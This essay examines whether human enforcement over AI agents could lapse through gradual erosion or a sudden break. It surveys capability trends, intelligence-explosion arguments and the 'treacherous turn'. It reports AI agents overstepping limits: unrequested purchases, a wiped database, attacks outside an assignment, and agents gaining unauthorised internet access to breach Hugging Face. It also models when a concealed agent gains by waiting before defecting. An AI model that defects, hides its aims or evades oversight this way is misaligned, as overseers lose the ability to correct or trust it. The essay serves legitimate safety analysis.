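# Gradual erosion or sudden break: how human enforcement over AI agents could lapse

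## What is enforcement over AI agents, and when has it lapsed?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on outside systems with little human direction. Agents already buy goods, enter contracts, pass work to other agents and handle data for several organisations at once. An agent acts for a person, firm or state, called its principal, which is legally responsible for what the agent does. Enforcement means detecting a breach of the rules, attributing it to whoever was behind it, and stopping or penalising that party. Most of the rules that apply to agents predate them, and competition law, consumer law and computer-misuse statutes all assume that someone can enforce them in this way.

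People could lose the ability to enforce rules on AI agents overnight or over a decade, and the speed determines whether anyone has a chance to correct course. Most research on the subject uses the term "loss of control", which usually concerns whether developers, or humanity as a whole, can still steer an AI system. Enforcement is narrower. For example, a developer may be able to switch a model off while a market regulator cannot tell which of a million agents broke a rule.

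### The links of enforcement

A hypothetical bakery chain uses an agent to buy flour at online auctions. A trading rule forbids bidders to tell each other their prices before an auction closes. The agent swaps planned bids with the agents of two competing chains, all three bid low, and the mill selling the flour loses several thousand euros.

To bind the bakery chain, the rule must first cover the act. If it forbids only agreements between persons, and no person at any of the companies knew of the exchange, a court may find no breach. Then somebody has to detect the violation. The mill sees low prices, which a weak week for flour would also produce, and the messages are in the records of three companies. Next, somebody has to attribute the bids to a particular agent and the agent to the bakery chain. An authority whose staff may handle a few dozen cases a year must then decide to open the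 case and reach a finding. Last, it must fine the chain or have the agent shut down, and the fine or shutdown must take effect. If any of these steps fails, the bakery chain keeps its cheap flour and pays no penalty.

Suppose the rule plainly covers the act, and each of the four remaining links holds in eight cases out of ten, given that the earlier ones held. About 41 violations in 100 then end in a sanction (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). If detection alone drops to one case in ten, only about 5 in 100 do, even if the courts work as well as before. A larger fine can make up for some of that drop if the principal can pay it.

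In the simplest cases, an agent's action is easy to trace. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before irreversible steps such as purchases. Because only one user, one agent and one company were involved, it was clear whose agent had acted.

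Tracing responsibility for an action gets much harder once agents recruit other agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a homeowner in 2030 who taps "Yes" when an AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with another company's model, a cluster of small open-source agents and an outside mapping service. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. By then the small open-source agents no longer exist, the mapping service disclaims responsibility, and no company recognises the agent that approved the connection. The homeowner is the easiest party to find but knew almost nothing about what the agents were doing.

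Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties every act of an AI system to a human principal, much as know-your-customer rules tie bank transfers to named people. "Thick" identification tells agents apart from one another as lasting units with coherent goals. They want thick identification because they expect that penalties on humans will often fall short, since principals cannot control agents perfectly, and because a penalty on the wrong agent does not deter the one that acted. Agents may not respond to penalties as this argument requires, but an authority that wants to shut an agent down still has to know which one to shut down.

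The last link is also weak because agents lack what *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls "identity friction", the difficulty a person has in shedding a name, a body and a record. The paper points out that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and take out new credentials, much as the owner of an indebted firm opens a "phoenix company" to escape the debts. Penalising the principal avoids this problem, but it punishes the principal for conduct it could not fully control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that when a person or corporation acts, the same party bears the consequence, which shapes what it does next. A fine paid by the principal does not change the agent's behaviour unless the principal changes the agent.

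Enforcement over AI agents has lapsed when, for some class of rules, the authority can no longer complete the enforcement chain often enough to give principals a reason to comply. A single unpunished violation is therefore not a lapse. Police forces miss most speeding, but drivers still slow down where they expect a camera.

### Authority on paper and in practice

Legal authority is the recognised right to make a rule and punish its breach. Effective authority is the power to get people to act on the rule. Lawyers have long drawn a similar contrast between law in the books and law in action. A government usually has both kinds of authority, but if it loses a province to rebels, its statutes can remain on the books there while someone else collects the taxes. Enforcement over AI agents could likewise lapse without any change to the written law.

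International relations theorists use "hierarchy" for a relationship in which one party has an accepted right to command and another has a duty to obey, and "anarchy" for one in which no common authority stands above the parties, as among sovereign states. Anarchy can still be fairly orderly, since states trade and keep most of their treaties, but each has to protect itself. "Effective anarchy" over AI agents would mean that the law still claims authority over them but nobody can enforce it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, banks at the leading edge of deployment have begun to protect themselves by blocking other enterprises' agents from customer accounts, because the banks cannot tell what the customer authorised. This is still far from anarchy, since a bank in a dispute can go to court.

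### Sudden for whom?

Whether a loss of enforcement is sudden or gradual depends on how long it takes compared with the time the responsible authority needs to respond, so a six-week loss could be either. The loss begins with the first sign the authority could have noticed and ends when the authority can no longer restore enforcement without unacceptable harm or expense. The response time is how long the authority needs to notice the problem, decide what to do and act. A loss is a sudden break if it is shorter than the response time, and a gradual erosion if the authority could have responded several times before it ended. Some losses leave time for exactly one attempt, so a great deal depends on getting it right.

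Suppose the agents at a payments company start to skip a compliance check, on a few transfers at first and on nearly all of them six weeks later. This change is gradual for the company's security team, which can withdraw an agent's access within a day and so has about forty chances to step in. It is sudden for a legislature, which needs two years to pass a statute and can't act within the six weeks.

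*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the underlying problem with a thermostat that measures a room's temperature once a year. The room will freeze even if the heater is powerful enough for any winter. Public authorities have more steps to complete than a thermostat. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists them as detection, verification, containment, removal of the threat and recovery, and warns that some losses of control could run faster than human decision cycles. Preparation can shorten this sequence. Stock exchanges, for example, automatically halt trading after a steep fall under rules set in advance, and Gruetzemacher proposes similar circuit-breakers for AI systems. Whether a loss of control counts as sudden therefore depends partly on the authority's preparation, as well as on the agents.

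### Visibility and intention

Writers on the subject often conflate the speed of a loss of control with whether it is intended and whether it is visible. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) separates speed from intention in its survey of the literature, but it describes "decisive" loss, which Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts with "accumulative" loss, as an "overt and quick takeover". A quick loss can also be hidden. For example, agents could copy an organisation's access credentials in one night and leave them unused for months. Gradual erosion could also happen in public view, with a regulator publishing a longer list of uninvestigated cases every year.

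Whether a loss of enforcement counts as gradual or sudden depends partly on whether the authority could detect it, because it must notice the loss before it can respond. A process that no available instrument can detect is sudden for the authority even if it took three years. If the signs were in the authority's own files and nobody read them, the loss was gradual, because the authority could have responded all along.

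Intention is the other source of confusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. It distinguishes an active form, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine oversight, from a passive form, in which people gradually lose control because they rely on AI so broadly for decisions and other important functions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) attributes that reliance to competitive pressure and trust in AI decisions, and adds that the decisions may become too complex or opaque for people to oversee. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as institutions come to need them less, belongs mainly to the passive form.

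Active and passive loss of enforcement can each be sudden or gradual. Gruetzemacher's examples of accidental loss include people who depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to manage without it, and groups of agents whose automated competition for resources escalates beyond control before humans can intervene. No system in either example tries to defeat oversight, yet the first takes years and the second may take minutes. Active loss can also be slow, for instance if an agent obtains slightly wider permissions every month to escape review.

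Uuk and colleagues use "unintentional" to mean that no human wanted the loss, whatever the AI system was pursuing. If a principal instead instructs an agent to evade oversight, a penalty on the principal punishes the person who chose the violation. When no human chose the violation, all the penalty can do is encourage better supervision next time.

Research has covered active and passive loss unevenly. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties that could enable active loss, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, in systems available up to mid-2025. They judged the evidence "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious weaknesses. The label is not an estimate of probability. They did not review passive loss, so their judgment gives no basis for ranking the two.

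### Three degrees of loss

Early writing on AI safety treated loss of control mainly as a threshold that a capable system either crosses or does not, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recounts, while newer work allows for partial and chronic forms. The best-known scale of this kind is the one in the *Loss of Control Playbook*. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control in them, and kept the 12 concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then distinguished three degrees by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm):

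- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, an inflation-adjusted threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies set in 2011 for cyberattacks on data that count as national-level events.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
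- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction, and accounts for the other four.

Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control proper. They class the Operator purchase as deviation, along with the case of a coding agent that wiped a company's production database despite an instruction to change nothing. The distinction matters in practice because the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses "loss of control" for the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct" a model, change it or switch it off. Read literally, that could cover an unwanted purchase. Stix and colleagues reject this reading because, they argue, the Code reserves the category for risks with a significant effect on the EU market.

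Of the three degrees, a strict loss is a complete and permanent lapse in enforcement, because nobody could restore the rules afterwards. A bounded loss is a lapse that lasts as long as containment fails, and enforcement may return with great difficulty. A single deviation is usually just a violation, and if someone notices and corrects it, enforcement has worked.

The scale is a poor guide to many deviations taken together, because it sorts events by the harm they do, whereas a lapse depends on whether the chain from rule to sanction still works. If 1.4 million violations cost a thousand dollars each and nobody is held responsible for any of them, the total reaches the Playbook's threshold, but each violation still counts as a deviation. The 12 scenarios do not help, since the smallest involves about $30 billion in damage. Persistence matters most for whether enforcement returns, but it is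 measured less well. Stix and colleagues used the same damage estimate for both axes, so the data cannot show a case that does little damage but is hard to stop. They left out human disempowerment as too uncertain, but they acknowledge that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" in which the moment of loss is hard to locate, and that some deviations may be early signs of worse.

### Control as what people can still do

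Chin and colleagues argue that most of this literature describes loss of control without first defining control. They define it as the ability to set goals that one can plausibly attain and then to achieve them reliably. Goals that would come true anyway do not count, so a person who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise. Control requires the ability to set and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention, enough capacity to deal with whatever the environment produces, and subordinate parts whose goals fit the main one. Loss of control is judged by what humans can no longer do, regardless of what the AI systems can do.

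Most of this carries over to enforcement. Sensing corresponds to detection, intervention corresponds to the sanction, and attribution is part of deciding on the right response. The requirement for capacity comes from cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a controller needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances it faces. An example is an authority's enforcement capacity, the number of violations it can investigate and sanction in a given period.

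Under this definition, humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with fake AI-generated evidence, where no agent needs to resist a judge or escape. The loss doesn't require superintelligence either, and they think losses of this sort have existed for a long time. Control also depends on who is exercising it and at what level. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep, and a market regulator may keep auctions honest while missing many individual breaches. Conversely, every company may command its own agents perfectly while the regulator can no longer keep the market fair.

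This broad definition is hard to apply. Chin and colleagues leave "plausibly" and "reliably" to be settled by context, so it is hard to say when a given regulator has lost control. They also treat the ability to reset goals as part of control. A regulator that stops pursuing small violations but reliably punishes large ones might therefore look fully in control, even though a whole class of rules is no longer enforced. They partly guard against this by counting it as a failure when worse goals replace productive ones. It is safer to measure enforcement by how often breaches of a rule, as it stands in law, lead to a sanction.

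### The competing hypotheses

According to the sudden-break hypothesis, human enforcement over AI agents would end before the authorities could respond, either because of a jump in capability or because many agents break their rules at once in a coordinated defection. According to the gradual-erosion hypothesis, unpunished violations and growing delegation would wear enforcement away over a period in which the authorities could have responded several times. Enforcement may also hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some experts think AI systems will never develop the capabilities needed for a catastrophic loss of control, or that monitoring will identify and prevent dangerous behaviour.

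## Could a jump in AI capability end enforcement abruptly?

Authorities can enforce rules on AI agents only while they keep some advantage in skill or speed. Investigators must understand what an agent did, security staff must cut off its access before it does more, and courts need records that it could not falsify. The argument for a sudden break is that AI progress could remove this advantage faster than institutions can adapt. That could happen if a new generation of models is far more capable than the last, or if AI systems take over AI research and accelerate it.

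The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an influential version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He sorted "takeoffs", the transitions from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, by their length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and leaves time for new laws and agencies. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so the outcome depends on what people prepared in advance. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to defeat them, and that the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. Such a system might also behave well until it could defeat those methods, which would make the change look even more abrupt.

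Both books are about the fate of humanity, but enforcement could fail at a much lower level of capability because one broken link is enough. For instance, the bakery chain's agent might only need to alter its message records well enough to fool an auditor.

### How steady progress can cause an abrupt failure

Enforcement can break suddenly even without a jump in capability. Suppose an agent must complete 32 steps in a row to evade a company's controls, and a single failure ends the attempt. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole attempt succeeds with probability p³². The table gives this probability for four values of p, and also for controls that take 64 steps to evade. In this model, halving the failure rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete in a row with the same chance of success. The last two columns use this relation to show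 how long an agent starting at p = 0.90 would take to reach each value of p if the length of task it can complete doubled every four or every seven months.

| Reliability per step | Success over 32 steps | Success over 64 steps | Months from 0.90 (doubling every 4) | Months from 0.90 (doubling every 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 4% | 4 | 7 |
| 0.98 | 52% | 27% | 10 | 17 |
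| 0.99 | 72% | 53% | 14 | 24 |

An observer who tests single steps would see reliability rise only from 95% to 98% over five or six months at the faster rate. Over the same period, the chance of getting through all 32 controls rises from about one in five to better than even. If the defender doubles the controls to 64, the chance falls only to 27%, and one further doubling in task length cancels that reduction.

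Real controls are more complicated than this. An agent may be able to retry a failed step, which makes evasion easier, but a failed step may also alert someone, which makes it harder. At 0.90 an agent fails 97 times in 100, so a company would have plenty of notice if it logged failed attempts, but almost none if it logged only successful intrusions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has run an experiment that resembles this example. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.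 An increase of about a third in the average number of steps therefore came with an increase in complete takeovers from none to 3 in 10 attempts.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step range in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new release. A rule that obliges developers to report only new models could therefore miss such a jump.

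If all 32 steps were equally hard, 3 successes in 10 would imply a reliability of about 0.963 per step, and 6 in 10 about 0.984. But ten attempts are too few to show that the success rate doubled, and the steps were probably not equally hard. In April the seven failed attempts completed about 18 steps on average, while equal difficulty would predict about 12. The model seems to have stalled on particular obstacles some way into the attack. A few hard controls may therefore protect defenders better than many easy ones, but a model that learns to pass one such obstacle could improve abruptly.

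AISI's ranges were also easier than most real targets. The model started with access to the network, no defenders responded to it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The results show that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network, but AISI does not claim that it could take over a bank's network.

### Capability during a two-year legislative process

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a human. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, time horizons at first doubled about every seven months and have doubled about every three months since 2024. Other estimates of the recent doubling time are slightly longer. AISI calculates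 4.2 months from METR's data for an 80% success rate, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) settled on 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

Suppose a legislature takes two years to pass a statute on AI agents, and drafts it for agents that can work alone for one hour. If task horizons double every four months, agents will be able to work alone for 64 hours by the time the statute comes into force. If they double every seven months, the figure will be about 11 hours. At either rate, drafters who wanted the statute to fit those later agents would have to write it before the agents existed.

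A 64-fold longer horizon does not make an agent 64 times as dangerous or 64 times as hard to police. A statute can remain useful as agents improve if, like competition law, it sets duties for principals without describing the technology. An increase of this size would most weaken rules with fixed technical thresholds and authorities that need new legislation before they can buy new tools or hire different staff.

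### What the measurements show

The trend in time horizons is the most common evidence for fast progress, but it has become harder to interpret as models improve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), about 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last figure was twice that of the best model two months earlier, but its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. AISI had the same problem with its shorter cyber tasks. When it lifted a cap on how much text a model could process per task, success rates rose too high for it to calculate a horizon.

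METR published a harder set of tasks on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completes tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete now doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about 100-fold in two years. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest the trend had not slowed by the autumn.

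Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the same update, models designed new evaluations of AI systems but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, because developers can then train them on millions of attempts. Much of what an agent would do to escape a control can be checked this way, since it either gains access or doesn't. Investigators deciding whether three low bids amount to collusion get no such feedback, so AI tools may help with that work later than they help the agents. Staying hidden is harder for an agent to practise, because it may never learn whether somebody noticed.

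Progress in 2026 also looked much steadier on broad measures than on individual tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, and the best score on it has risen by a steady 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation runs a single test, ARC-AGI-3, made up of unfamiliar interactive environments that humans can all solve. The best model scored about 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with different supporting software, which used features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working memory. The index can rise steadily while scores on individual tests jump because, as in the 32-step example, a task that needs many things to go right stays out of reach for a long time and then comes within reach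 quickly.

OpenAI's risk ratings also rose quickly. In February 2026 the company treated a model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution, and in September it designated GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model. Those seven months are less than a third of the two-year legislative process described above. However, the labels are OpenAI's own judgment, and even a steady rise in capability would move a model into a new category at some point, so a new label doesn't by itself show a sudden jump.

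The most direct evidence on rule-breaking comes from a test that AISI reported at the end of September. In a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, without being asked to. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the newer model may have been more able to carry out such attacks, more likely to try, or both. Whatever the reason, an authority that had planned for the earlier model's rate would have faced more than four times as many violations with the same number of investigators.

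### The intelligence-explosion dispute

All of these measurements were made while people still directed AI research. The more extreme form of the argument is that AI systems will take over that research and make progress much faster, an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in the 1960s. Chan and 21 colleagues took up the idea in September 2026. The group includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

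They concentrate on software because a better AI system can be used for research almost at once, while better chips need factories. In this feedback loop, more capable AI systems act as a larger research workforce, which then produces still more capable systems. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 on a research task of up to eight hours. Expert-level systems that cost no more to run than today's would then equal about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands employed at the leading companies.

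Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality, A, as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour adds, and β measures how fast the remaining problems get harder. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Estimates by Anson Ho and a colleague, from the history of three subfields of AI, put r between 1.2 and 1.9.

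Averaged over the subfields, these estimates imply that each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Software would then be about 500 times better, compared with about 14 times better at a constant pace, and progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. A two-year legislative process that began on the same day as the first doubling would still have seven months left.

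Several things could slow this down. The 17 months begin only when AI does all AI research, which it does not yet do, and the calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data. The uncertainty range for r extends below 1 in two of the three subfields, and progress fades if r is below 1. The historical data also come from years in which computing power grew rapidly along with the workforce, so some gains attributed to software research may have depended on more computing power. Training a leading model can take three months or more, regardless of its designers' ability. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, and say that an explosion driven by software alone may be impossible if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest models.

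In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) argues that the most extreme kind of growth, which approaches infinity at a fixed date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date, and he emphasises the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes. The difference between these curves matters less for enforcement than it does mathematically, because either could raise capability faster than an authority can respond, long before the two diverge.

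The evidence on whether the acceleration has begun changed in November 2026. *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, analyses "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems alone speed up progress, without growth in human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues cite it for the conclusion that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion, although newer systems are probably getting close. Anthropic had also found no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress.

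On November 5, METR published an investigation of Anthropic based on 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's more cautious overall range of 1.3 to 3 times and its rough estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the increase.

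Anthropic's earlier finding is therefore out of date as an argument against acceleration. The conclusion drawn from Cunningham and colleagues holds up better because it concerns AI progress that keeps accelerating on its own, whereas METR measured how fast Anthropic moved with human researchers in charge and AI mostly assisting them. METR also acknowledged that the index behind the twofold figure covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months but had little confidence in that judgment.

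Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but a regulator with no more access than the public would have to take the estimate on trust.

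The unreleased models also help to reconcile METR's result with Epoch's steady index. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when the models Anthropic had kept internal are included. An authority that relies on published models would therefore notice a change in pace months after it began, leaving it less time to respond.

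Forecasters moved their timelines earlier after METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Before the report, the most bullish of them had given it an even chance of happening before 2029. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His warning is notable because he had long expected a fairly gradual takeoff, but it is an expert's judgment rather than a new measurement.

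Agents' measured performance on actual research work is more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November, reports that its agents' estimated success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run models. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the company's data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real workplaces. He finds that the length of real tasks that agents at OpenAI could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

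An earlier METR experiment supports him. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The best model achieved an improvement of about 1.5%, and two made no real progress. METR estimated that some of the models were not cheaper than human researchers at any budget, and that the rest were cheaper only up to a certain budget, which was $3,300 at most.

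Naam's objection is strongest against forecasts that human-led research will end in 2027. It is weaker against the possibility that agents will improve faster than a slow authority can respond, since success on four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI still nearly tripled in seven months.

### The reply that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that institutions will lack time to adapt. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Methods can advance quickly, but adoption depends on habits, training, liability and law. Factories, for example, needed decades to benefit from electric motors because they first had to reorganise their buildings and work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace,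 and more slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

They also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change things in the world. A very capable model can do little without access to accounts, machines and money, and organisations decide how much access to grant. On this view, a jump in capability in a laboratory does not by itself threaten a competition authority. The bakery chain would have to buy the new model, connect it to the auctions and let it place bids, and the authority would have time to learn from the first cases that went wrong.

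Some evidence from 2026 supports them. METR's November results showed that models remain weak at open-ended judgment, which did not surprise Kapoor, and OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks that take four to eight hours. Institutions can also react within weeks when they have to, as AI companies did when they paused some of their training after incidents that summer.

AI companies have adopted AI quickly in their own work. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company has strong reasons to adopt its own product, so they are weak evidence about hospitals or town councils.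 But they show that organisations can hand over complex digital work within about a year when they want to.

Agents have caused harm before anyone deployed them, which is a harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation on an internal test of cyber skills. As Chan and colleagues describe it, the agents coordinated with one another, gained internet access without authorisation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents could cause harm without any customer adopting them. The distinction between intelligence and power still holds, since the agents became dangerous when they obtained access that OpenAI had meant to deny them. But the incident shows that an organisation may lose control over what access its agents have.

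Slow adoption can even make a sudden break more likely. Public authorities are usually cautious, and they have procurement rules and privacy duties that a trading firm does not. If they take ten years to use AI well while the principals they police take two, violations could outgrow enforcement for most of a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions can adapt, but enforcement depends on the institutions that break the rules not adapting much faster than those that uphold them. Chan and colleagues think attackers and defenders could keep pace with each other in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, where both can work at the speed of AI, but a regulator that still reads the evidence by hand could not keep up.

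## Could AI agents defect together at a moment chosen to succeed?

A more capable agent threatens enforcement only if it uses that capability to defect, which means deliberately departing from its rules or instructions. An agent that can plan may also choose when to defect. Enforcement could then end abruptly even if capability had risen smoothly, because the agent would have complied until it expected to succeed.

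### The treacherous turn

Bostrom named this idea the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence*. He imagines an AI system with goals that its overseers would oppose. It cooperates while it is weak, because open resistance would lead them to retrain it or switch it off. Its good record persuades them to give it more access, and once it is strong enough to win, it defects without warning. Tests of its behaviour can't rule this out, since a harmless system and one waiting for its chance would both pass.

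The argument makes strong assumptions about a system's goals, foresight and ability to conceal its plans. Its goals must reach beyond the current task, because an agent that only wants to finish today's invoices gains nothing from power next year. It needs enough foresight to understand who oversees it, what they would do if they discovered its goals, and how its chances of success will change. It must also keep its plan out of everything its overseers can inspect, including the written reasoning that many models produce before they act. A system that learned to plan before it learned to conceal its plans would probably reveal them. The review by Uuk and colleagues found only weakly plausible evidence of the properties such a system would need.

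Bostrom also describes a version with no hidden plan. An AI system that wants to make its sponsor happy does useful work while that is its best method. Once it can stimulate the sponsor's brain directly, the same goal leads to very different behaviour. A much smaller change would be enough to create this problem for a regulator. If the bakery chain's agent wants only cheap flour, it may obey the auction rules while collusion is easy to detect and break them when detection becomes unlikely.

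### When does waiting pay?

One inequality captures the agent's choice in its simplest form. Let success be worth 1 to the agent and failure 0. Its chance of success is p₁ today and p₂ in the next period, and h is the probability that the developer replaces it before then. Acting today is worth p₁ on average. Waiting is worth (1 − h) × p₂, because the agent can act later only if it is still running. It does better to wait when

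(1 − h) × p₂ > p₁

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent has a 10% chance of succeeding now and a 15% chance in the next period. If h is 0.2, waiting is worth 12%, so the agent waits. If h is 0.4, waiting is worth 9%, so the agent acts now. The two options are equal when h is one third.

Fast replacement therefore leads agents to act early, when they are less likely to succeed. Suppose the chance of success starts at 10% and grows by half each period until it reaches 100%. With h at 0.2, the agent waits six periods and then is certain to succeed, but about 26 in 100 such agents last that long (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The developer replaces the other 74 without learning what they intended. With h at 0.4, all 100 agents act at once; 10 succeed, and the developer sees the other 90 fail.

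The 90 failures help only if somebody learns from them. If the developer replaces each failed agent with a similar one and nobody improves the controls, ten attempts at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds.

An agent that expects a jump in capability may wait even if replacement is fast. Suppose its chances of success are 10% now, 15% in the next period and 60% in the one after, with h at 0.4. Waiting one period gives it a 9% chance of success (0.6 × 0.15), but waiting two gives it about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). An agent also has less reason to fear replacement if it expects its successor to share its goals, a possibility Bostrom raises. If half of successors would share them and could carry on from the same position, an h of 0.4 has the same effect as 0.2, and the agent in the first example waits again. Frequent new models therefore bring defections forward only if training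 changes what the models pursue.

### The commitment problem

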